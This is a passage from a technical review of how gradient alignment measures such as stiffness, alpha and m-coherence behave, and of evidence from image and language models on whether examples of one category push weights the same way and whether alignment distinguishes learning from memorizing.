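where $W_j$ is the share of the training improvement that comes from weight $j$, and $r_j$ refers to the whole data distribution. Applied to an endless supply of examples like those in L, each with its own private feature, it gives 0.8 for four training examples, the same fraction as in the previous section. The derivation assumes that training and test gradients follow the same distribution, which stops being true as the network fits its training data. In Liu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, predicted and measured ratios agreed well at first and scattered more later, though they stayed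 correlated.

Gradient confusion measures only conflict. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, study how fast networks train, and what matters to them is whether a step for one example sets another back. The confusion bound is a number $\zeta \ge 0$ such that

$$g_i\cdot g_j \ge -\zeta \quad \text{for every pair } i\neq j$$

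The worst pair therefore determines the smallest possible bound, and perpendicular gradients get the same score as identical ones. The table compares the measures at the first training step on L, M, and the version of L with example 4 mislabeled.

| Measure | L | M | L with one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign stiffness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine stiffness | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
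| m-coherence | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient diversity | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest confusion bound | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Confusion is the only measure here that doesn't distinguish L from M, and the only one that distinguishes M from the mislabeled dataset. In M, no two examples have anything in common. In the mislabeled dataset, the three pristine examples have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and −0.5 with the corrupt one, so the average cosine is zero. An m-coherence of 1 often indicates unrelated gradients, but it can also come from equal amounts of agreement and conflict.

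### Long gradients and fitted examples

Alpha gives more weight to longer gradients. For two identical gradients of length 1 and a third of length 1 at right angles to them, the squared length of the sum is 2² + 1² = 5 and the sum of the squared lengths is 3, so m-coherence is 5/3, or about 1.67. If the third gradient has length 10 instead, these become 104 and 102, and m-coherence drops to about 1.02, even though the first two gradients are still identical and the average cosine is still 1/3.

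Both answers are correct. In the second case, nearly the whole step serves a single example, and m-coherence reflects that. But the cosine is a better guide to whether two examples belong together. Mehta and colleagues compromise by dividing the average dot product of different examples' gradients by the square of the average gradient length. On the same gradients, this measure falls from 0.33 to 0.02. Differences in length can also reverse a comparison. The 2023 study of language models found greater alignment for one type of text by other measures, but the average squared distance between gradients showed no effect or possibly the opposite, likely because that type of text had longer gradients.

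Very short gradients cause a different problem. An example's gradient is close to zero once the network has fitted it. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove that if only a fraction $p$ of the examples still have nonzero gradients, alpha for the whole sample is $p$ times alpha for that fraction. Setting the gradients of L to zero one after another lowers alpha from 5/8 to 1/2, 3/8 and 1/4, even though the remaining gradients overlap as much as before. Alpha can also rise if the fitted example's gradient was poorly aligned with the others. Cosines have the opposite weakness, because a nearly fitted example with a tiny, erratic gradient counts as much as any other.

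A model with one weight shows how much alpha can change during a single run. Chatterjee and Zielinski train it on two examples, one with input 2 and target 3, the other with input 1 and target 9.

| Weight | Gradient of first example | Gradient of second example | Cosine | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −6 | −9 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −7.5 | undefined | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | −7 | −1 | 0.24 |
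| 3 (end) | 6 | −6 | −1 | 0 |

Alpha goes from its maximum to its minimum during training, even though the data stay the same. Comparing two training runs at the same training loss is therefore better than comparing them after the same number of steps.

### Sample size and mini-batches

Alpha from a small sample is usually too high, because each example agrees perfectly with itself and self-pairs make up a larger share of a small sample. With equally long gradients, the expected value is

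$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_m] = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{m}$$

With an unlimited supply of examples like those in L, alpha would be 0.5. A sample of four gives 0.625, and a sample of one always gives 1. This upward bias matters far more when the true value is small. If alpha is really 0.0004, a sample of 100 gives about 0.0104, which is 26 times too high, while a sample of 50,000 gives 0.00042. Subtracting 1 from m-coherence removes the self-pairs, but the result still grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so values from samples of different sizes aren't comparable.

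Averaging over mini-batches raises alignment too. The average of $k$ randomly chosen gradients keeps their common part and has only $1/k$ of their variance, which leads to

$$\alpha_{\text{batch}} = \frac{k\,\alpha}{1+(k-1)\,\alpha}$$

If alpha is 0.01 for single examples, it is 0.56 for batches of 128. Sankararaman and colleagues measured cosines between batches of this size, so their figures are weak evidence of how closely the gradients of two individual examples align.

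Alignment in many image networks can only be measured with batches, because these networks use batch normalization. This common type of layer rescales each signal by its mean and spread over the current mini-batch. The loss on one picture then depends on the other pictures in the batch, so the picture has no well-defined gradient of its own. Replacing the batch's statistics with stored running averages restores a gradient for each example. But the averages lag behind when the network changes quickly, which inflates alpha, and the substitute gradients leave out each picture's effect on the others.

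Chatterjee and Zielinski instead compute alpha for whole mini-batches and solve the formula above for the single-example value:

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{batch}}}{k-(k-1)\,\alpha_{\text{batch}}}$$

The formula assumes that batches are drawn at random with replacement, which is not quite how training works. On AlexNet without batch normalization, where both methods are possible, the inferred and directly measured values were almost identical. The inferred value is an average, so it cannot show which examples agree. Measuring one category at a time would require batches of that category alone, whose means and spreads may differ from those in normal training.

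### Layers and noise

A figure for the whole network can hide large differences between its parts. Alpha for the network is the average of its layers' alphas, weighted by each layer's share of the total squared gradient length. In L, the common weight and the idiosyncratic weights can be treated as two parts, each with a share of one half, so alpha is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 5/8. Suppose a layer with 10 percent of the squared length has an m-coherence of 1 and the rest of the network has 40. The overall figure is 36.1, even though one layer is fitting examples separately. Chatterjee and Zielinski, who call the whole-network figure "a blunt instrument", saw this in AlexNet trained on random pixels.

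Noise makes it hard to compare groups by their average cosine. Two categories may push the weights in exactly the same direction on average and still have a low cosine between individual examples, simply because each gradient has a large idiosyncratic component. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, correct for this with

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

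where $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average cosine between the groups and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the averages within them. If both groups have an internal cosine of 0.04 and the cosine between them is 0.02, the corrected value is 0.5. The correction assumes that idiosyncratic components are independent across examples, and it becomes unreliable when the internal cosines are themselves close to zero.

Even a well-measured alignment doesn't show what the examples have in common. Kim and colleagues rewrote the same questions in several answer formats, such as true/false or a choice among four letters, and compared the gradients of language models. The corrected cosine was near 0.4 for different tasks in the same type of format, but near 0 for the same task in different types of format. Without the rewriting, alignment between two sets of science questions could easily have been mistaken for shared knowledge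 when it came from the letters A to D.

### Raw gradients and Adam's steps

All these measures use raw gradients, but Adam doesn't move the weights along the raw gradient. At the first step on L, alpha is 5/8 with either optimizer, but the held-out example improves 0.8 times as much as a training example under plain gradient descent and only 0.5 times as much under full-batch Adam. Fort and colleagues trained their networks with Adam but computed stiffness from raw gradients, so their results show how a plain gradient step on one example would have affected the loss on others at that point in training.

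The same mismatch affects data attribution, the attempt to trace a model's behavior to particular training examples. TracIn, a widely used method, adds up gradient dot products over several saved versions of a model. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports that this is exact for stochastic gradient descent but leaves out the rescaling that other optimizers apply. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.11 between estimates based on plain gradient descent and the true contributions of examples under Adam.

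The Taylor expansion still works with any optimizer. Replacing $-\eta g_a$ with the step the optimizer actually takes gives the change in *b*'s loss, but it is hard to say which part of that step belongs to *a*. Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so its step is not a simple sum of contributions from the examples, as *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) explains. One workaround is to hold the running averages fixed and calculate the step that *a*'s gradient would produce on its own. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for data attribution, does this during training because the calculation needs Adam's running averages from the step at which the model used the example.

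## Do examples of one category really push the weights the same way?

A year before Chatterjee's paper, Fort and colleagues measured whether images of the same class have similar gradients. They trained fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet20, a 20-layer image network. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small gray pictures of clothes in ten classes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). None of the networks used batch normalization, so each image had its own gradient.

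At chosen points in training, they froze the weights, computed the gradient for each picture in a fixed set, and compared the gradients in pairs. The set had about 500 pictures for the datasets with ten classes and about 3,000 for CIFAR-100.

### Stiffness over a training run

In a convolutional network trained on Fashion MNIST, stiffness within a class was high from the start. A training step on one picture helped the network classify other pictures of the same class but had no consistent effect on other classes. Fort and colleagues suggest that the network was learning crude features early on, such as a class's typical brightness. Stiffness within a class then stayed high while stiffness between classes rose, so a step on a picture of a shirt began to help the network classify shoes.

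Once a network began to overfit, both kinds of stiffness fell, eventually to zero. At that point, a training step on one picture of a shirt no longer helped with other shirts on average, even those in the training set. The pattern was much the same for pairs of training pictures, pairs of held-out pictures and mixed pairs.

Fort and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a task with three labels: one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Within-class stiffness started high and fell towards zero, while between-class stiffness started negative and rose towards zero.

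They also measured how stiffness between two pictures of the same class depends on the distance between them, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their pixel vectors. Stiffness fell with distance, and they used a straight-line fit to estimate the distance at which it reached zero. This "dynamical critical length" shrank during training and was shorter at higher learning rates, even among networks with the same training loss.

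### Oaks, maples and living things

CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into superclasses of five, such as trees (oak, maple, palm, pine and willow). Fort and colleagues trained a ResNet20 on only the 100 fine labels, to about 60 percent test accuracy, and then sorted the class stiffness matrix by superclass.

Stiffness was highest within a class. Between two classes of the same superclass it was lower, but noticeably above the average for different classes. A weaker pattern roughly followed the division into living and non-living things. That comparison included only classes from different superclasses, so pairs of similar classes, such as two kinds of tree, cannot account for it. Both effects lasted through training, although all the stiffness averages drifted towards zero.

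This is the paper's most interesting result for anyone looking for categories in gradients, because the training labels never grouped oaks with maples. Within-class stiffness is much weaker evidence, since two pictures of the same class share a label as well as a subject.

### What a shared label produces by itself

The last layer of a classifier multiplies its input features $h$ by a set of weights to get one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p$. Let $y$ be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient for the weights of class $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,h$. For two examples *a* and *b*, the dot product of the last-layer gradients is therefore

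$$g_a\cdot g_b = \big[(p_a-y_a)\cdot(p_b-y_b)\big]\,(h_a\cdot h_b)$$

The first factor compares the two error vectors, and the second compares the features. Suppose there are ten classes and an untrained network gives each a probability of 0.1. Each error vector then has one entry of −0.9 and nine of 0.1. The first factor is 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.9 if the examples share a label, and 2 × (−0.09) + 8 × 0.01 = −0.1 if they don't.

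The calculation has not used the pictures yet. In many networks they cannot change the sign, because a ReLU sets negative features to zero, so $h_a\cdot h_b$ is never negative. Two images of random static will push the last layer the same way if both are labeled "cat".

| Number of classes | Error vectors, same label | Error vectors, different labels | Cosine, different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
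| 3 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

This simple account predicts high within-class stiffness before training, when a network cannot yet tell classes apart. It also predicts negative stiffness between classes at the start, especially with three classes, which matches the results for BERT on MNLI. Finally, it predicts that training and held-out pictures will behave alike, because raising the "cat" score helps every picture labeled "cat".

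High within-class stiffness of this kind does not guarantee a coherent average gradient. With ten equally common classes, the first factor is 0.9 for one pair in ten and −0.1 for the other nine, so its average is zero. If all the examples had the same features, their gradients would cancel completely.

With ReLU features, the fall of within-class stiffness to zero during overfitting has to come from the layers below the last one. Two error vectors with the same label always have a positive dot product, because both are negative in the entry for the correct class and positive in every other entry. ReLU features are never negative, so the last-layer gradients of two examples of a class never oppose each other.

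Shared labels don't explain the superclass result either. When predictions are uniform, the error vectors of an oak and a maple have the same dot product, −0.01, as those of an oak and a truck. Later in training, the last layer should even produce the opposite of what Fort and colleagues found. Suppose the network has narrowed each tree down to the five tree classes, with a probability of 0.2 for each, and each vehicle down to five vehicle classes in the same way. The dot product is then −0.2 for an oak and a maple, but 0 for an oak and a truck. Only lopsided mistakes would change this. For example, the error vectors of oaks and maples could align if the network took both for willows.

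The layers below can behave differently, because each error vector passes through the output weights before reaching them. Suppose three classes have output weights of (1, 0.3) for oak, (1, −0.3) for maple and (−1, 0) for truck, and the network predicts one third for each. The error that reaches the layer below is (−0.67, −0.30) for an oak and (−0.67, 0.30) for a maple. The dot product of these two errors is 0.35, while that of the original error vectors is −0.33. Both examples push the layer below to increase the first feature. The labels don't make the output weights of oak and maple similar, so that similarity must come from the pictures.

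### Taking the label out

A direct test would keep the weights and the pictures as they are and compute the gradients with shuffled labels. Suppose that the features of two pictures have a dot product of 0.8 if the pictures show the same kind of thing and 0.5 if they don't. With ten classes and uniform predictions, the last layer gives these dot products:

| | Same assigned label | Different assigned labels |
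|---|---|---|
| Same kind of picture | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Different kinds of picture | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The assigned label determines the sign here, and the content of the pictures changes only the size. Fort and colleagues did not report a comparison of this kind or stiffness without the last layer.

The closest evidence on this question comes from Papyan (2019), *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*. For each image, Papyan computed the gradient for every possible label, up to a scaling factor, then averaged these gradients for each combination of true class and assigned label. In two-dimensional maps of the averages for networks trained on ImageNet, the averages clustered by assigned label early in training, whatever the images showed. From about epoch 18 in one network and epoch 10 in another (an epoch is one pass through the training data),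 they clustered by true class.

The label arithmetic predicts the early pattern but not the later one. Once a network is confident, a cat with the label "dog" has an error of about +1 for cat and −1 for dog. Its dot product with the error of a cat labeled "truck" is 1, and so is its dot product with the error of a horse labeled "dog". Since these are equal, the later pattern must come from something about the images, presumably that two cats have more similar features than a cat and a horse. Averages and flattened maps reveal little about how closely two individual images align, though.

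Leaving out the last layer is only a partial control, because the second-to-last layer still receives much of the label signal. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, uses the fact that the gradient in every fully connected layer is a product of the features entering the layer and the error passed back to it. In networks of eight such layers, class differences in the errors were strong near the output and faded towards the input. Class differences in the features also grew with depth, so both factors should make class structure in the gradients strongest near the output.

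Papyan also found that the strongest directions mostly correspond to classes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, about ten directions stood out among the gradients computed under all possible labels, and they disappeared when Papyan removed the class averages.

A cleaner control uses the gradients of the network's scores instead of its loss, which removes the error vector. Dot products between these gradients make up the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a step for one example changes the output for another. Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, computed this kernel for a ResNet20 trained on MNIST, with 12 images per class. The values were larger for pairs of images from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The same pattern appeared when they used the gradients of the last hidden features, which don't involve the last layer's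 weights.

This calculation uses no labels, but labels shaped the weights during training. The blocks therefore show that training makes pictures of one class alike for the network, but not that they were already alike for it before training.

Seleznova and colleagues also worked out what the blocks imply for the speed of learning under a squared-error loss. Suppose the kernel is $\gamma_d$ for an example with itself, $\gamma_c$ for two examples of one class and $\gamma_n$ for examples of different classes, with $m$ examples per class. Errors that belong to single examples shrink at a rate proportional to $\gamma_d-\gamma_c$, while errors that distinguish one class from another shrink at

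$$(\gamma_d-\gamma_c) + m\,(\gamma_c-\gamma_n)$$

With values of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 and 100 examples per class, the network would fit individual examples at a rate of 0.8 and what a class has in common at a rate of 10.8, which is more than 13 times as fast. This happens even though two examples from the same class overlap only slightly more than two from different classes.

### Two classes under one label

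He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, removed the shared label in a different way. They studied how a training step on an input $x$ changes the network's output for another input $x'$, and called a network locally elastic if the change is large for similar inputs and shrinks as they become less alike. One of their measures divides the change in output by the slope of the loss at $x$, which removes the effect of the size of the error at $x$. For small steps, this measure is again a dot product of output gradients.

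In their main experiment, they gave 500 fives and 500 eights from MNIST one label, and 1,000 threes and nines the opposite label. They trained a network to tell the two sets apart, recorded how a training step on each five or eight changed the output for the others, and used a standard clustering method to split the fives and eights into two groups. The label could not separate the fives from the eights, because they all had the same one.

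The table gives the accuracy of the split, in percent, for the six pairs of digits that are hardest to separate by their pixels. Guessing would give 50. The last three columns use the same measure and a squared-error loss.

| Pair | Clustering on pixels | Linear network | Two-layer ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 71.0 | 64.1 |
| 4 and 9 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 63.8 | 69.5 |
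| 7 and 9 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 64.6 | 91.3 |
| 5 and 9 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 67.8 | 97.6 |
| 3 and 5 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| 3 and 8 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 87.4 |

The linear network is also a control for input similarity. In a linear network, the change at $x'$ relative to the change at $x$ is $(x\cdot x'+1)/(|x|^2+1)$. This ratio depends only on the pixels, and the network's splits are no better than those from clustering the pixels directly. In a wide two-layer ReLU network with random weights, the ratio includes another factor, the fraction of the hidden units responding to $x$ that also respond to $x'$. Two digits with dissimilar pixels can therefore still be close for the network.

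Photographs gave much poorer results. On six pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the measure used in the table separated the classes with 50.5 to 53.6 percent accuracy. The highest accuracy from any variant was 63.0 percent, for cars and birds, and no variant exceeded 54.2 percent for dogs and deer. He and Su used a two-layer network for these tests, so the poor results may be due to the network rather than to the photographs. Even so, the evidence for unlabeled categories still comes mostly from digits and the superclasses.

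A follow-up, *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021), used a revised measure based on predicted probabilities. In its classification experiments, training on one example changed predictions for related examples more than for unrelated ones. This difference appeared very early, well before the networks reached their final accuracy.

Input similarity might partly explain the superclass result. The critical length shows that pixel distance matters even when two pictures share a label, and pictures of trees may look more alike than pictures of a tree and a truck. Fort and colleagues did not compare oak–maple pairs with oak–truck pairs at the same pixel distance. Without that comparison, which would be easy to add, we can't tell how much of the effect is due to anything beyond similar color and texture.

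### One equation, separate gradients

Networks that predict physical quantities train without class labels. In *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, James Amarel and colleagues trained networks to emulate the flow of a compressible gas. Each network receives the gas's density, momentum and energy on a grid of 128 by 128 points and predicts their values one time step later. The data came from three families of starting conditions, with 6,500 simulations each. All the simulations obey the same equations, so a network that had learned those equations should improve on every family when it trains on one.

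This mostly didn't happen. On test data, a gradient from one family strongly influenced predictions within that family but had almost no effect on the others. The pattern held for a convolutional network with about 13 million weights and a transformer with about 5 million, and also for three families of viscous flows. Even within a family, the influence faded quickly as the time between the two states grew, although the equations are the same at every moment.

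So gradients can align within an unlabeled category. But the category here is a type of starting condition, and the physics shared by all the examples had little apparent effect. Influence also fell as the distance between two states in feature space grew. The families may therefore be separate only because their states look different, as with the trees and trucks.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because Amarel and colleagues weighted the overlap between gradients by curvature, which discounts directions in which many examples change the network's output. For instance, if two examples each have a single output and their gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, the plain dot product gives each example half as much influence on the other as on itself. Curvature weighting reduces that fraction to about 6 percent with a regularization term of 0.1, and to zero without regularization.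 The raw gradients of different families could therefore overlap considerably even where the paper reports "almost no influence" between them.

### Language models

In a language model, each next token acts as a label, so two texts with many words in common also share many targets. *TFGN* (2026) compared gradients from six kinds of text in a model with about 398 million weights. Python and JavaScript had an average absolute cosine of 0.418, and every other pair was below 0.05. *TFGN* attributes the similarity to overlapping syntax, and shared brackets and keywords could well produce it without a shared direction for programming. The model also has a modified architecture meant to keep new text from overwriting earlier learning, so ordinary models may give different figures.

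A cosine near zero between two categories is hard to interpret without the cosine within each. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports both kinds for Janus-Pro-7B, a model that interprets and generates images. Over about 200 mini-batches, the average cosine was 0.0405 between batches of the understanding task, 0.0063 between batches of the generation task, and −0.0001 between the two tasks. The noise correction from the previous section changes the last figure to −0.006, which is still practically zero. The two tasks therefore seem to push the weights in unrelated directions. Alignment within each task is real but very small, and it must be even smaller between single examples, because these cosines compare gradients averaged over batches.

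Positive cosines need a baseline too. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) assumes that in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, every gradient contains the same dominant direction regardless of the task. Averaging preserves that direction, so even unrelated tasks look aligned. In the form of reinforcement learning that the paper analyzes, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and the coefficients on their gradients sum to zero, which removes the shared direction. Consistent with this, *ACLArena* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning in four domains, the weight changes specific to each domain had cosines of at most 0.004 in absolute value. But these changes accumulated over whole training stages, so they don't show whether examples within a domain had similar gradients.

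Gradients that are useful for classification don't necessarily align within a category. *Grad Detect* (2026) detects false answers from the cosines between an answer's gradient and reference gradients for categories such as correct answers. It worked about equally well whichever reference category it used.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, gave a model with 32 billion weights the same pieces of insecure code as target answers to two sets of prompts. One set described the code as being for teaching or research. Gradients in the model's final attention layer were often aligned within each set, and often perpendicular or opposed across the sets. Recurring phrases in the prompts might explain this difference, but shared target tokens cannot, because both sets had the same ones.

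Giordani's calculation exaggerates how opposed the gradients are, which Giordani reads as a sign that the two framings pull the model in opposite directions. Giordani subtracted the average gradient before computing the cosines. For example, the gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), which have a cosine of −1. Any two groups of equal size with different averages end up with exactly opposite averages after this step.

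Similar texts don't necessarily produce similar gradients. *GradientSpace* (2025) found that, across 500 pairs of sentences, the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content) correlated poorly with the similarity of their gradients in Llama 2-7B. Single-example gradients are noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

In the largest study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers that models with 7 and 35 billion weights gave to 80 questions. The estimate is a curvature-weighted dot product between the document's gradient and the answer's gradient, so the same documents should help two answers that have similar gradients.

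Examples largely did push the weights the same way for questions that need the same procedure with different numbers, such as finding the slope of a line. A document's influence on one such question predicted its influence on another in three of the four combinations of model and task. This was not true of factual questions, where the models relied on mostly different documents for each one. Factual questions such as "What is the tallest mountain?" seem to have no common direction of their own, even though people would readily group them together. Slope questions do have one, although they also share much of their wording in both the question and the worked answer.

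## Does alignment distinguish learning from memorizing?

A network trained on partly wrong labels has to learn and memorize at once. It can learn what a 3 looks like from the correctly labeled 3s, but it can only memorize a 3 labeled "7". If the coherent gradients hypothesis is right, the gradients of pristine examples (those with correct labels) should reinforce each other, so the network should fit them before the corrupt examples (those with wrong labels).

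### Right and wrong labels in one training set

Chatterjee tested this in 2020 on MNIST, using a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. In five versions of the training set, Chatterjee shuffled the labels of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the digits. About one shuffled digit in ten gets its correct label back by chance, so shuffling 25 percent leaves 77.5 percent of the examples correctly labeled. Chatterjee trained all five networks the same way, and each reached 100 percent training accuracy.

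The network trained more slowly on datasets with more noise. Within each mixed dataset, it fitted pristine examples faster than corrupt ones. Its speed on the pristine examples was closer to its speed on the clean dataset, while its speed on the corrupt examples was closer to its speed on the fully shuffled dataset.

Speed is only indirect evidence about gradients, so Chatterjee also estimated how much each group contributed to the falling loss. If $g$ is the sum of all per-example gradients and $g_p$ the sum of the pristine ones, the pristine examples' share of the loss reduction at a small step is

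$$f_p = \frac{g\cdot g_p}{g\cdot g}$$

and the corrupt examples supply the rest. With 25 and 50 percent noise, the pristine share started out larger and later fell below the corrupt share, once the network had fitted the pristine examples.

When pristine examples are the majority, their larger share is unsurprising. As a check, Chatterjee randomly reassigned the designations "pristine" and "corrupt" and recomputed the shares, three times for each noise level. At 25 and 50 percent noise, the shuffled curves never crossed, although the real ones had.

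With 75 percent noise, only 32.5 percent of the examples were pristine, and the signal was much weaker. The corrupt examples contributed more of the loss reduction throughout, and so did the "corrupt" group in the shuffled versions. The real data differed from the shuffled versions only by a slight downward slope in the pristine share. Chatterjee then compared the average contribution per example over the first ten steps, which corrects for group size, and called the result "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

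The estimates used only 400 examples and 600 of the network's roughly 1.6 million weights. Three shuffles are too few to show how often chance would produce such curves. The crossing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because fitted examples have almost no gradient left, so it would appear in any network that fits pristine examples first, whatever the reason.

Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020) later reported that the hypothesis also held for ResNet, Inception and VGG networks trained on ImageNet. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet with random labels on half the images. The images that kept their original labels had higher m-coherence than the randomly labeled ones, and the network learned them much faster.

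### Real images and noise images

For their main comparison, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on the same labels with every image replaced by random noise. They used plain stochastic gradient descent without regularization. Both networks reached almost perfect training accuracy, but only the one trained on real images did well on unseen ones.

They saved each network whenever its training loss fell by another 1 percent, and measured m-coherence on 50,000 examples. On real images, m-coherence rose from about 1 to a peak of about 40 within the first few epochs, stayed around 20 while the loss fell, and ended near 1. On noise images, it also started and ended near 1, but usually stayed below 5 in between.

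If the gradients all had equal length, values of 40 and 5 would mean average cosines of only about 0.0008 and 0.00008. The difference between the two networks therefore shows up only in the sum over thousands of examples.

### Why coherence rises and falls in every run

M-coherence followed broadly the same course on real and random data, starting low, rising, and then becoming low again. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore attribute this course to optimization rather than generalization. They know of rare exceptions, such as a fully connected network on MNIST, where coherence starts high because the pattern in the data is so easy to find.

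The fall is the easier part to explain, because the gradients of fitted examples become negligible or perpendicular to the rest.

Alpha for the whole network is a weighted average of the alphas of its individual weights, so the rise can happen in two ways. First, weights on which the examples already agree can take a larger share of the gradient length, as in the two-layer version of dataset L, where the common weights came to supply nearly all of the gradient. Second, agreement on a single weight can grow. In the earlier model with one weight and two examples, if training starts at −5 instead of −1, the gradients are −26 and −14 and alpha is 0.92, then rises to 1 before the fall already described.

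Alignment also spikes briefly at the start of training, which the usual plots leave out. During AlexNet's first few steps on ImageNet, each example in a sample of 50,000 helped thousands of others, even when the images were pure noise. The spike lasted while the loss was above 6.9, the loss of a network that gives all 1,000 labels equal probability. A network with random weights can do worse than this, and correcting that helps every example, including unseen ones, so the test loss fell along with the training loss.

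A single m-coherence value is therefore weak evidence of whether a network is learning or memorizing. A value near 1 could come from training on noise images or from the last epochs of training on real ones, when the network is presumably fitting the remaining examples one at a time. For this reason, Chatterjee and Zielinski also plotted coherence against training loss.

### Easy and hard images

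In real datasets, networks reliably learn some images early and others late, which is a milder version of the contrast between pristine and corrupt examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski suggest that images are easy when their gradients align with those of many others, so that most training steps help the network learn them.

To identify them, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times from different random weights, stopped each run at 50 percent training accuracy, and counted how many of the eight networks misclassified each image. All eight networks got 252,186 of the 1,281,167 images right, and all eight got 248,551 wrong. If each network had been right on a random half of the images, each of these groups would contain only about 5,000 images.

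They then built an easy dataset from images with at most three failures and a hard one from images with at least five, each with 500,000 training and 50,000 test images. A new ResNet-50 trained on the easy dataset had clearly higher m-coherence and a smaller generalization gap than one trained on the hard dataset. During ordinary training on all of ImageNet, m-coherence also peaked much higher for the easiest images than for the hardest. AlexNet learned the same images early, though the difference in coherence was smaller.

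A network trained on hard images classified only 17 percent of the easy test images correctly, while one trained on easy images got 71 percent. This counts against a competing explanation, that gradient descent learns simple functions first and complicated ones later. On that view, hard images lie close to the boundaries between classes, and easy images lie far enough away that even a crude boundary classifies them correctly. A network trained on hard images would then learn precise boundaries and should classify the easy images correctly too.

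This result counts against that version of the idea, but it has other possible causes. Chatterjee and Zielinski chose the images by score alone and don't mention balancing the classes. If some classes are mostly easy, the network trained on hard images saw few examples of them. Uneven classes could also raise the coherence of the easy dataset, since it would contain more images of each common class. The hard dataset probably also has more mislabeled and ambiguous images.

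Chatterjee and Zielinski tested whether easy images are easier to fit regardless of what else is in the dataset. They trained AlexNet on one image at a time, using 500 of the easiest and 500 of the hardest. It needed 43.12 steps on average to fit an easy image and 40.76 to fit a hard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that difficulty arises only from an image's relation to the others. That goes too far, because fitting a single image is an unusually simple task. The network can raise the score of one label for every input, without learning to tell images apart.

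### AlexNet on random pixels

The result that is hardest for the hypothesis to explain came from the same comparison of real and noise images with AlexNet, an older and shallower network. On noise images, m-coherence in the sample of 50,000 reached 40, as high as the ResNet-50's peak on real images. AlexNet's own peak on real images was more than twice that, and its peak on noise came much later in training. Still, at the noise peak, each image helped the network fit 40 images on average, even though the network learned nothing it could use on new ones.

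Chatterjee and Zielinski responded by measuring each layer separately. In the first convolutional layer, which reads the pixels, m-coherence was about 1 on noise images and much higher on real ones. The difference also appeared with all 1.28 million training images. In the fully connected layers near the output, coherence was comparable for the two datasets. In their explanation, the first layer memorized the noise images, each of which pushed its weights in a different direction, while the coherent upper layers raised the average for the whole network.

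Memorization in one layer can make the next layer look perfectly coherent. This happens, for example, when the earlier network with two hidden units is trained on M, the dataset in which no two examples have anything in common. Each input feature has its own weight into each hidden unit, and the output combines the two hidden units using one weight for each.

Each training example in M has its own feature, so it changes only its own first-layer weights. The four first-layer gradients are therefore perpendicular and have an m-coherence of 1. But all four examples use the same two output weights, and increasing those weights lowers the loss on each example. Their second-layer gradients are identical and have an m-coherence of 4, the maximum.

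If all weights start at 0.01, the two layers contribute equally, and m-coherence for the whole network is 2.5, the same as for dataset L in the linear model, which generalizes. The network's m-coherence falls towards 1.6 during training, because larger output weights lengthen the first layer's gradients, but it never reaches 1.

This coherence does not help the network predict the held-out example. By the end of training, each hidden unit's response to a training example has a magnitude of about 0.5. No training example uses the held-out example's feature, so that feature's first-layer weights are still 0.01 and the hidden units barely respond to it. The output weights have grown to about 1, but the prediction is only 2 percent of the target. The training examples' gradients align in the second layer only because the first layer has already memorized those examples.

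The same mechanism could explain a figure like AlexNet's. A sample of 50,000 ImageNet images has about 50 per label. Suppose the lower layers have memorized the noise images so well that all 50 with the same label produce the same features, and images with different labels produce perpendicular features. The gradients in the last layer then form 1,000 perpendicular groups of 50 identical vectors, so m-coherence there is 50.

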